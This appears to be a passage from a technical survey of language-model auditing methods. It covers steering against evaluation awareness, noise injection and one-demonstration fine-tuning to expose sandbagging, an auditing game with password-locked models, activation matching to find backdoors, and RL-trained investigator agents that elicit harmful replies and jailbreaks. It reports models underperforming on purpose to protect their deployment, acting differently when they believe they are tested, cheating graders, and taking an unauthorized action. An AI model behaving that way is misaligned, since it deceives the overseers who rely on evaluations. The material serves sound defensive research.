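In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This time, an automated pipeline wrote the prompt pairs for three vectors: awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were also better, because they came from the same kind of procedure as the tested vectors. The researchers built them from pairs of sentences about ordinary events, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

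Suppressing the three vectors reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behavior in the automated audits. The largest effect was on cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The average deception score rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

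Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an investigator model that read concerning transcripts using a tool that translates activations into sentences. The card's section on model internals reports no steering against test awareness. In some transcripts, the audited model internally treated the situation as a test, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorized action. Test awareness can therefore accompany bad behavior too, perhaps because nothing seems to be at stake or because the model is performing for the researchers. Suppressing awareness in such a case might make the model behave better.

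On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the new system card reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behavior.

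The objection is strong because a readout about a test can appear next to a choice without having caused it, and a judge that reads the transcript can't rule this out. Steering experiments give better evidence of cause because they change the awareness and measure what happens. The cards for the 5.1 and 5.2 models document awareness in more detail than the Sonnet 4.5 card did, but offer less evidence of its effects.

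Outsiders can run a simpler experiment by telling the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a coding environment that offered a tempting shortcut. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice tried the line in only one such environment and calls the result tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is so large that a steering experiment on the 5.2 models seems overdue.

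*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions. This may still be compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's added line also named an objective. If a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for, steering with a vector for "this is a test" could have little effect.

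### Ruling out general damage

If a steered model behaves worse, the vector may have removed the awareness of being tested that was holding back a bad disposition. It may also have damaged the model's judgment in general or changed something besides awareness. Random control vectors are meant to check for general damage, since a vector that worsens behavior only by disturbing the model should do no more harm than a random one.

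Such a comparison is fair only if both vectors disturb the model equally, and Luo and colleagues argue that equal length doesn't guarantee this. Later layers may respond strongly to a push in one direction and ignore an equally long push in another. They therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another:

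$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{neutral}}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

Here $p$ is the model's ordinary distribution, $p_{cv}$ is its distribution with the vector added, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a small push in each direction. For every vector, Luo and colleagues adjust $c$ until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the behavior under investigation.

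A random control vector matched to a test-awareness vector by length can disturb the model much less than one matched by KL. Suppose a test-awareness vector of length 4 produces a KL of 0.1, and a random vector of the same length produces 0.001. Since KL grows with the square of the length, the random vector has to be about ten times as long to disturb the model equally. Mack and Turner's comparison has this weakness, because MELBO picks the vectors of a given length that disturb the later layers most. The Sonnet 4.5 controls matched the tested features only in length. For the contrastive vectors, one of which led to the file deletion, even the lengths didn't match, because Anthropic had not standardized them.

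The number of controls matters as well. If $k$ of $B$ control vectors have at least as large an effect as the tested vector, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With ten controls, $p$ can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if none of them has any effect. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, several tested vectors led to misaligned actions and none of the controls did, which is more convincing than a single comparison. But the tested vectors overlap in meaning, so they don't count as independent results.

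### Three families of control vectors

Luo and colleagues used 960 controls to test one vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They had built the vector for the open model Qwen3-14B and measured its effect on 128 questions as a change in the logits of the two possible answers. The average effect was 4.23. They compared it with three families of 320 controls each, all matched by KL:

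- **Isotropic** vectors point in completely random directions.
- **PCA** vectors are random combinations of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomized** vectors come from the same prompt pairs as the tested vector. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to reverse the difference before averaging.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the vector | Corrected $p$ | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
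|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The preset significance threshold was 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. The vector passed against the isotropic and PCA controls but failed against the sign-randomized ones. This failure looks serious because randomly reversing pairs is supposed to remove the concept and keep everything else about how the vector was made.

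The last column shows why the failure is hard to interpret. The cosine measures how closely a control's direction matches the tested vector's, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A quarter of the sign-randomized controls had a cosine of at least 0.5, and the four that beat the vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. These controls therefore shared much of the tested vector's direction.

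The three pairs from the beginning of this section show how this happens. Reversing only the second pair turns $(2, 1)$ into $(-2, -1)$, and the three differences then add up to $(5, -2)$, which has a cosine of 0.93 with the original vector. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The part of the control that lies along $v$ shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but so does the control's total length, so the ratio stays about the same. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical spread of the cosines as

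$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|_2^2}}$$

This is large when the individual differences point mostly along $v$, so pairs that isolate a concept cleanly also produce controls that retain much of it. For the tested vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The spread was at least 0.44 in all 21 tested combinations of model, behavior and layer, though the models were all related Qwen models.

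The test is still valid. Its $p$-value is correct if, without a real effect, either order within each pair would be equally likely. But a failure could mean either that the vector isn't special or that the controls were too similar to it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

The 960 controls also show how closely a vector must align with the tested one to have a similar effect. Controls with a cosine near 0 had on average 29% of the tested vector's effect, those near 0.3 had 73%, and those near 0.9 had 97%. If a vector beats random directions, its direction matters, but many other directions, which might deserve other labels, would work nearly as well. Reversing the tested vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90, which general damage to the model could hardly explain. Auditors could also reverse a test-awareness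 vector. If the model misbehaves more both when they suppress the vector and when they strengthen it, damage is the more likely explanation.

A stricter part of the full test used the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects to check whether the vector still worked on the questions where it was weakest. The vector failed this part against all three families, although the researchers hadn't established how often the test would miss a real effect. A vector for switching from English to French passed the full test on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the standard can be met.

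### When an anti-sycophancy vector suppresses true agreement

Control vectors can't show whether a label is too narrow. A vector that makes a model disagree with everyone would pass a test for reduced sycophancy if all the users in the test were wrong. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round," and asked whether it agreed. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations before disagreeing and before agreeing.

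On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the unsteered model usually agreed with whichever side the user took, with an average agreement of 93%. Steering reduced this by 89%. The unsteered model agreed with correct statements of clear scientific fact 96% of the time. Steering reduced this by 14%, making the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. Testing only the false statements would not have revealed this drop, because the model rejected nearly all of them even without steering.

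The vector affects sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement, so it does more than push the model toward "no." Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupy different regions of the model's activation space, but the vector overlaps equally with both. The activations thus contain a distinction that steering with this vector can't use. Buchan leaves open whether better-constructed vectors could.

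Luo and colleagues found a similar problem using 64 science facts, each tested once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This pattern looks more like opposition to the user than a preference for the truth.

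Vectors for test awareness need an equivalent check. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature may help a model recognize fraudulent emails and dishonest requests as well as artificial scenarios. Suppressing it could make the model more gullible and therefore more likely to follow harmful instructions, which is the main change Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5's longer audits. An auditor could test for this by steering the model while it sorts ordinary emails into genuine and fraudulent. If steering makes it label more of the fraudulent ones as genuine, some of the misbehavior in the audits may come from reduced suspicion rather than a disposition that test awareness had been hiding.

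## Adding noise to the weights or briefly fine-tuning them

A model that recognizes a test may also do badly on it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they may release a model with too few if it scores below its real level. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, define sandbagging as strategic underperformance, meaning that the model or its developer deliberately caused it.

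An auditor can look for sandbagging by adding noise to a model's weights. If the model is already performing as well as it can, the noise should only lower its score. A sandbagging model has some mechanism that suppresses its ability. If the noise disables that mechanism but leaves enough of the ability intact, the score goes up.

### Raising a score with random noise

The test by Tice and colleagues has four steps:

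1. Run a benchmark on the unmodified model and record its score $b$.
2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and run the benchmark again.
3. Raise $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.
4. Repeat the sweep five times with new noise and take the best score $m$.

The improvement ratio is $\phi = m/b$. A model that scores 40% normally and 60% in its best noisy run has a ratio of 1.5.

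The researchers made models sandbag in three ways. They instructed some to answer incorrectly. They password-locked others by fine-tuning them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. With Mistral Large, the biggest model, they used only the third method. They asked it for maximum performance but also gave it a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math.

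| Model | Benchmark | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, instructed to fail | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, instructed to fail | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, instructed to fail | School math | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, password-locked | School math | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, given an incentive | School math | 1.08 | 1.52 |

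The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every combination of model and benchmark. The largest gain, Phi-3-medium's, is less impressive than it looks because the model started with such a low score. That score must have been below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would have multiplied its score by more than 2.5. The math results are better evidence because a model can't guess the answer to a multi-step problem. Mistral Large solved two thirds of 30 such problems without noise, and two of its noisy copies solved all of them. Without noise, its reasoning mentioned keeping its score low to protect its deployment, but the reasoning of those two copies didn't mention the note.

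The table also shows a weakness, which is that honest and sandbagging models can have similar ratios. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.14 on one benchmark when honest and 1.18 on another when sandbagging. An honest model's ratio can exceed 1 by chance because $m$ is the best of about 500 noisy scores. A simple classifier given only the ratios still classified 96.2% of cases correctly in models it had not been trained on, with most of its errors on Phi-3-small.

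### The auditing game

Models that researchers have simply told to fail may be easy to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest between two teams.

The red team built five models and chose the benchmarks. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher on some benchmark when given its password, proving it had the ability. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it came from, but the red team could give it odd habits that might attract suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which benchmarks. For comparison, it had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model known to be honest. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging,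 and at most 50% confident that each honest one was.

The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them.

| Model | What the red team had built | Suspicion, phase 1 | Suspicion, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many benchmarks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
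| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B whenever the password was missing, so it made the natural mistakes of a weaker model. In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught a model trained on deliberately bad code because it made errors such as returning all but the last row of a table, but Cedar's transcripts contained no errors of that kind.

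Prompting didn't help either. The blue team tried system prompts ranging from promises of reward to psalms, and many of them raised honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. Probes trained to detect dishonesty in the activations gave high readings on Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team didn't rely on them. The blue team's most striking error was on Yew, a padded copy of the model it was using as its honest reference. It had expected a larger model to do better and took Yew's poor scores as a bad sign.

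After the game, the researchers tried noise injection on Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't, compared with around 2 for models that were only instructed to sandbag. The ratio correlated with how far a model's performance had fallen below that of the original model (a correlation of 0.74), and this pattern was much the same with or without the password. Noise injection can therefore suggest that a model is capable of more than it shows, but not that it is hiding anything.

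### Training on one correct answer

The blue team's best method was to train a model on a single demonstration. It picked a question that the model usually got wrong and Claude Opus 4 got right, trained the model on Claude's answer for up to 64 passes, and kept the version that scored highest on the whole benchmark. Taylor and colleagues later filled in the combinations that the blue team had not had time to try. The table gives some of the scores, in percent:

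| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar | Hacking puzzles | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab (honest) | Graduate-level science | 55 | 65 | – |
| Yew (honest) | Graduate-level science | 26 | 35 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (honest) | Reasoning | 61 | 71 | – |

One demonstration restored all the hidden performance on every benchmark where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, but it often helped honest models too. Excluding tic-tac-toe, there were ten combinations of honest model and benchmark, and scores rose by about five points or more in five of them. Cedar gained nine points on a coding benchmark where it was sandbagging slightly, while Baobab gained ten in science, where it was not sandbagging.

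Training on one benchmark and testing on another didn't solve this problem. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but a coding demonstration also raised honest Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning score by 10 points. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking puzzles, hardly improved on them after training on anything else. The blue team had no time to train Oak on the puzzles, so the team's suspicion of it dropped to 49%. The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had uncovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, but no model improved and most scores fell.

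### Two models that gain 15 points

A higher score after brief fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 75 after training on one demonstration. Model A could answer all 75 from the start but deliberately got 15 wrong. Model B could also solve all 75, but it wrote 15 of the answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, until the demonstration showed it the right form. Something similar to B happened with Maple, whose tic-tac-toe score rose from 5% to 48% when the blue team put an example game in the prompt, partly because Maple then made fewer formatting errors in its moves. The blue team took the increase as strong evidence of sandbagging.

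The gain is even weaker evidence if sandbagging is rare. Suppose ten of 100 models sandbag, and training raises the scores of nine of them by 15 points or more. If it does the same for 18 of the 90 honest models, only nine of the 27 models with large gains, or one in three, were sandbagging.

A developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model is can ignore the difference between A and B, because both can answer 75 questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on demonstrations before measuring dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. The difference does matter to an alignment auditor, because only A is deceiving its developers.

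The success with Cedar and Oak may also not carry over to models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Such a model could perform well whenever it seems to be in training and still sandbag elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on.

### Training a reference model to match the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to use fine-tuning without changing the suspect model at all. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{S}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{R}(x;\theta)$ is that of the reference model with weights $\theta$, the training minimizes

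$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{R}(x;\theta) - h_l^{S}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. The reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. It gets no chance to learn what the suspect does when a rare trigger appears, because the training prompts almost certainly don't contain one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores how much they still differ:

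$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{R}(x),\, h_l^{S}(x)\big)\Big)$$

To make the scores comparable, the researchers converted them to $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. They tested 12 models, including eight with backdoors and one that sandbagged. On prompts with the actual trigger, 11 of the 12 had a $z$ above 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5% of a normal distribution. The exception was DeepSeek-7B, which they had tested for political censorship. Its $z$ was 0.85.

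An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so it matters more whether related prompts stand out. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, most on everyday topics. For the backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a $z$ of about 6. The sandbagging model, a version of Gemma 2, did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it saw a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a $z$ of 12.7, so the method pointed to the right kind of test without the model answering any questions.

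These results don't include a false-alarm rate, because all 12 models were chosen for a known or suspected behavior. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 26 of the 518 groups will exceed the cutoff even in a clean model. An auditor can therefore use the scores to rank topics to investigate, but not to decide whether a model is clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports false alarms for its weight-based detector, which at first flagged two of six clean models. After the researchers adjusted for how much fine-tuning had changed each model's weights overall, the detector flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

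The choice of reference model also matters. When the researchers audited two Qwen models with a Llama reference, the $z$ for the trigger prompts fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4. A large difference also doesn't show what caused it. One of the 12 models had learned to cheat automatic graders on coding tasks, and prompts that disclosed how a grader worked ranked first. But nearly all of that model's extra training was on graded tasks, so the difference might have appeared even if the model had never learned to cheat.

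### When training teaches the behavior

Fine-tuning the suspect model can create what the auditor is looking for, a problem that activation matching avoids. The clearest case in the auditing game is tic-tac-toe, where honest Baobab's score rose from 28% to 98% after one demonstration. Because the opponent always played the same way, Baobab could win by copying the moves it had just learned.

Oak's result on the hacking puzzles is harder to interpret. Oak gained 36 points, although its password unlocked only 13. The Llama model the red team built Oak from scored 57% on the same puzzles and 63% after the same kind of training, close to Oak's final 64%. Much of Oak's gain therefore probably came from repairing damage done by the red team's fine-tuning, and a smaller part from learning. An auditor who treated all 36 points as concealed ability would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

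Still, a single demonstration contains little graduate-level science, so a large gain in that subject mostly reflects knowledge the model already had. The same reasoning doesn't work for dispositions, because any competent coding model can write a vulnerable query, and a few examples may be enough to make it do so. If the insecure coder writes vulnerable queries after training on such examples, the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether it wrote them before. This is why Kane and colleagues limit the training and use control models.

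## Training an investigator model by reinforcement learning

An auditor can avoid teaching the target a behavior by leaving the target's weights unchanged and training a separate investigator model. The investigator writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge (usually another language model) scores how strongly the reply shows the suspected behavior. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to make the investigator more likely to write prompts like the ones that scored well.

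In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li and colleagues report that Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning this way in 2022 to elicit harmful replies in general. Li and colleagues' investigators take a description of one specific behavior as input, so an auditor can ask for vulnerable database queries, for example, rather than for any harmful reply.

### How the investigator learns from scores

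Let $b$ be the description of the behavior and $\pi_\phi(x \mid b)$ the probability that an investigator with weights $\phi$ writes the prompt $x$. A typical objective is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid b),\ y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,s(b, y) + \lambda \log p(x)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the target's distribution and $s$ is the judge's score. The term $\log p(x)$ is strongly negative for gibberish, so it penalizes unnatural prompts, much as EPO does. If $R$ is the reward (the whole expression in brackets) and $\bar R$ is a baseline, the training moves the weights in the direction

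$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar R)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid b)\big]$$

The policy gradient makes a prompt more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. Suppose the investigator writes four equally natural prompts, and the judge scores the reply to one of them 1 and the replies to the others 0. If the baseline for each prompt is the average reward of the other three, the successful prompt's reward is 1 above its baseline and each of the others is a third below.

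Reinforcement learning does not require passing gradients through the target or the judge, so the auditor can score whole replies, which GCG cannot do directly. But if all four replies in a batch score 0, the investigator learns nothing about how to elicit the behavior, and when the behavior is rare, this happens in nearly every batch. Researchers call this a sparse reward.

Once one kind of prompt earns reward, the investigator writes that kind more often, which gives it more chances to earn further reward, and other kinds disappear. An auditor may then end up with many prompts that all use the same strategy.

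### Predicting the prompt from the reply

In Li and colleagues' simplest task, the investigator receives an exact string $y$ and has to write a prompt that makes Llama-3.1 8B produce it. The researchers avoid the sparse reward by scoring prompts with $\log p(y \mid x)$ instead of a verdict. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, and it rises gradually even while the target still never writes the string. Their full objective is

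$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(x \mid y)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x)\big]$$

The middle term is the investigator's entropy, which is high when it writes many different prompts for the same string. The last term penalizes improbable text.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt $x$ with probability $p(x \mid y)$, the probability that the prompt was $x$ given that the target replied with $y$. Suppose a plain question has a prior probability of $2^{-40}$ and leads to the reply one time in 16, while a string of gibberish has a prior probability of $2^{-150}$ and always leads to it. The investigator would then write the question $2^{106}$ times as often as the gibberish. An auditor would want this preference for realistic prompts, but the researchers set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$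 to 0.1 in one of their main experiments, which penalizes strange prompts much less.

The training has three stages:

1. **Reverse the target.** Collect the target's replies to a large number of ordinary prompts, then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. Getting replies is easy, and each one supplies an example for the much harder task of working backward.
2. **Prefer what works.** Have the investigator write several prompts for each string and compare them in pairs. Train it to favor whichever prompt makes the string more probable. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), approximately optimizes the same kind of objective as a policy gradient.
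3. **Penalize old strategies.** Train further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956.

After the first stage, the investigator's prompts are on the right topic but rarely work. In a test with 574 harmful strings, it found a working prompt for only 2.6% of them, even with 25 attempts per string. After DPO, it found one for 98.8%, but it had often converged on asking the target to repeat the text.

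The third stage addresses this with the reward

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar\pi_{i-1}(x \mid y)$$

where $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is a mixture of the investigators trained so far. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$. A request to repeat the string has $\log p(y \mid x) = -0.5$, and the earlier investigators would write it with a log-probability of −10, so its reward is $-0.5 + 5 = 4.5$. A passage that leads naturally into the string elicits it less reliably, at −2, but the earlier investigators would hardly ever write it, at −40. Its reward is 18, so the new investigator learns to write such passages instead.

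Li and colleagues tested this on 4,096 strings that the model had produced as continuations of web text. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average score | Best prompt for each string | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
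| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO more than halved the entropy. In the second round the investigator started to write tables of facts, and in the third it wrote openings that the string naturally continues. The mixture's average prompt is worse than DPO's, but its best prompt is better because different strings need different strategies. After too many rounds of DPO, the investigator's scores could drop sharply and it began to write gibberish.

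### From exact strings to described behaviors

An auditor usually has a description of the reply, not its exact text. Li and colleagues express the description as a question about the reply, called a rubric, together with the desired answer. They then train one model to write a reply that fits the rubric and another to write a prompt to elicit that reply. A single model trained directly on the judge's score did no better than one trained only on examples (both scored −1.13), while the two-model version reached −0.70.

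One set of rubrics covered 3,600 wrong answers to common questions, such as the claim that bulls charge at red capes because the color angers them. The investigators succeeded on 85.2% of the rubrics, but they needed only one success in 25 attempts at each. If all prompts were equally effective and independent, a success rate of about 7.4% per prompt would produce that result. The reverse model without DPO reached 81.7%, so most of the success came from learning to write relevant prompts rather than from reinforcement. With 75 attempts across three rounds, the investigators' success rate rose to 93%.

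Some of these successes are weak evidence of what the model believes. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, one investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target responded with details about vampire saliva. Many readers would call that fiction. In addition, the judge that guided the training was the same Llama model as the target, so it may share the misconceptions it was supposed to detect.

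A second set of 3,804 rubrics came from descriptions in a manual of psychiatric disorders, and the investigator models elicited matching replies for about 81% of them. They also elicited harmful answers from Llama-3.1 8B on all 50 requests that a model should refuse, though the researchers warn that their grader produces some false positives. An investigator with only 1 billion parameters had a success rate of 84%, so an investigator can be smaller than the model it audits.

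Although the investigator had trained only against Llama, its prompts also succeeded on up to 28% of those 50 requests with GPT-4o and on 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its first-stage examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include jailbreaks written by people. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude. Much of the investigator's success on GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have come from jailbreaks written by people.

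### The propensity bound

Li and colleagues' second model searches for a prompt that produces one particular reply, but the target may never express the behavior in those words. In June 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, introduced a more flexible reward called the *propensity bound* (PRBO). In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explained that the reward for very rare behaviors had been too sparse, so Transluce made it smoother by sampling replies from a separate proposal model. The proposal model shows the behavior more readily than the target does, and the reward depends on how likely the target is to produce the same replies.

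The bound follows from a short calculation. Let $z$ now stand for a transcript, $B$ for the set of transcripts that show the behavior, and $p(z)$ for the probability that the target produces $z$. The auditor wants $P(B)$, the sum of $p(z)$ over $B$, but has only samples from a proposal $q$ that produces nothing outside $B$. Then

$$P(B) = \sum_{z \in B} p(z)\ \ge \sum_{z:\,q(z)>0} q(z)\,\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right]$$

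The inequality holds because the second sum leaves out any transcripts that $q$ never produces. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log P(B)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(z) - \log q(z)\big]$$

Suppose the proposal produces eight transcripts equally often, and each has a probability of $2^{-20}$ under the target. In base-2 logarithms, $\log p$ is −20 and $\log q$ is −3, which gives a bound of −17, so the target shows the behavior with a probability of at least $2^{-17}$, or about 1 in 131,000. The bound is exact if no other transcripts show the behavior. But if 1,024 transcripts show it, each with the same probability of $2^{-20}$, the true probability is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The bound is still $2^{-17}$, which is 128 times too low, because the proposal never produces the other 1,016.

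The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the proposal to the target's own distribution over transcripts that show the behavior:

$$\log P(B) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(z) - \log q(z)\big] = \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid B)\big)$$

The best proposal misbehaves in just the ways the target would. A low bound can mean that the behavior is rare or that the proposal is bad, and the auditor can't tell which from the number alone. A high bound is more informative, with two caveats. First, the proposal must stay inside $B$. If the auditor used the target itself as the proposal, every $\log p(z) - \log q(z)$ would be zero, and the formula would put the probability of any behavior at 100%. Second, the inequality applies to the exact average. An estimate from a few samples can exceed that average by luck, especially if the auditor tries many prompts and reports the highest estimate.

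In practice no proposal stays perfectly inside $B$, so the reward also includes the judge's score. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes an implementation that samples a reply $y$ from the proposal and combines two terms, which amounts to

$$R(x, y) = \lambda S(x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

The score $S$ favors replies that show the behavior, and the other terms correct for how much less likely they are under the target. The same use of Jensen's inequality shows what the average reward bounds:

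$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

If $S$ is zero for replies that show the behavior and minus infinity for all others, the left side is $\log P(B)$ again. With a graded score, the left side depends on both how often the behavior occurs and how strong it is, so an auditor can't read it as a frequency.

The investigator now learns even from prompts whose sampled replies never show the behavior. Suppose one prompt elicits the behavior with a probability of $2^{-17}$ and another with $2^{-14}$. In 64 ordinary replies to each, the auditor would almost certainly not see the behavior at all. With a good proposal, the second prompt earns three more bits of reward than the first, and the investigator moves toward prompts like it. In the 2026 implementation, both the target and the proposal stay fixed while the investigator trains.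 Once its prompts start to elicit the behavior, ordinary replies from the target become useful too, and for those the correction is zero.

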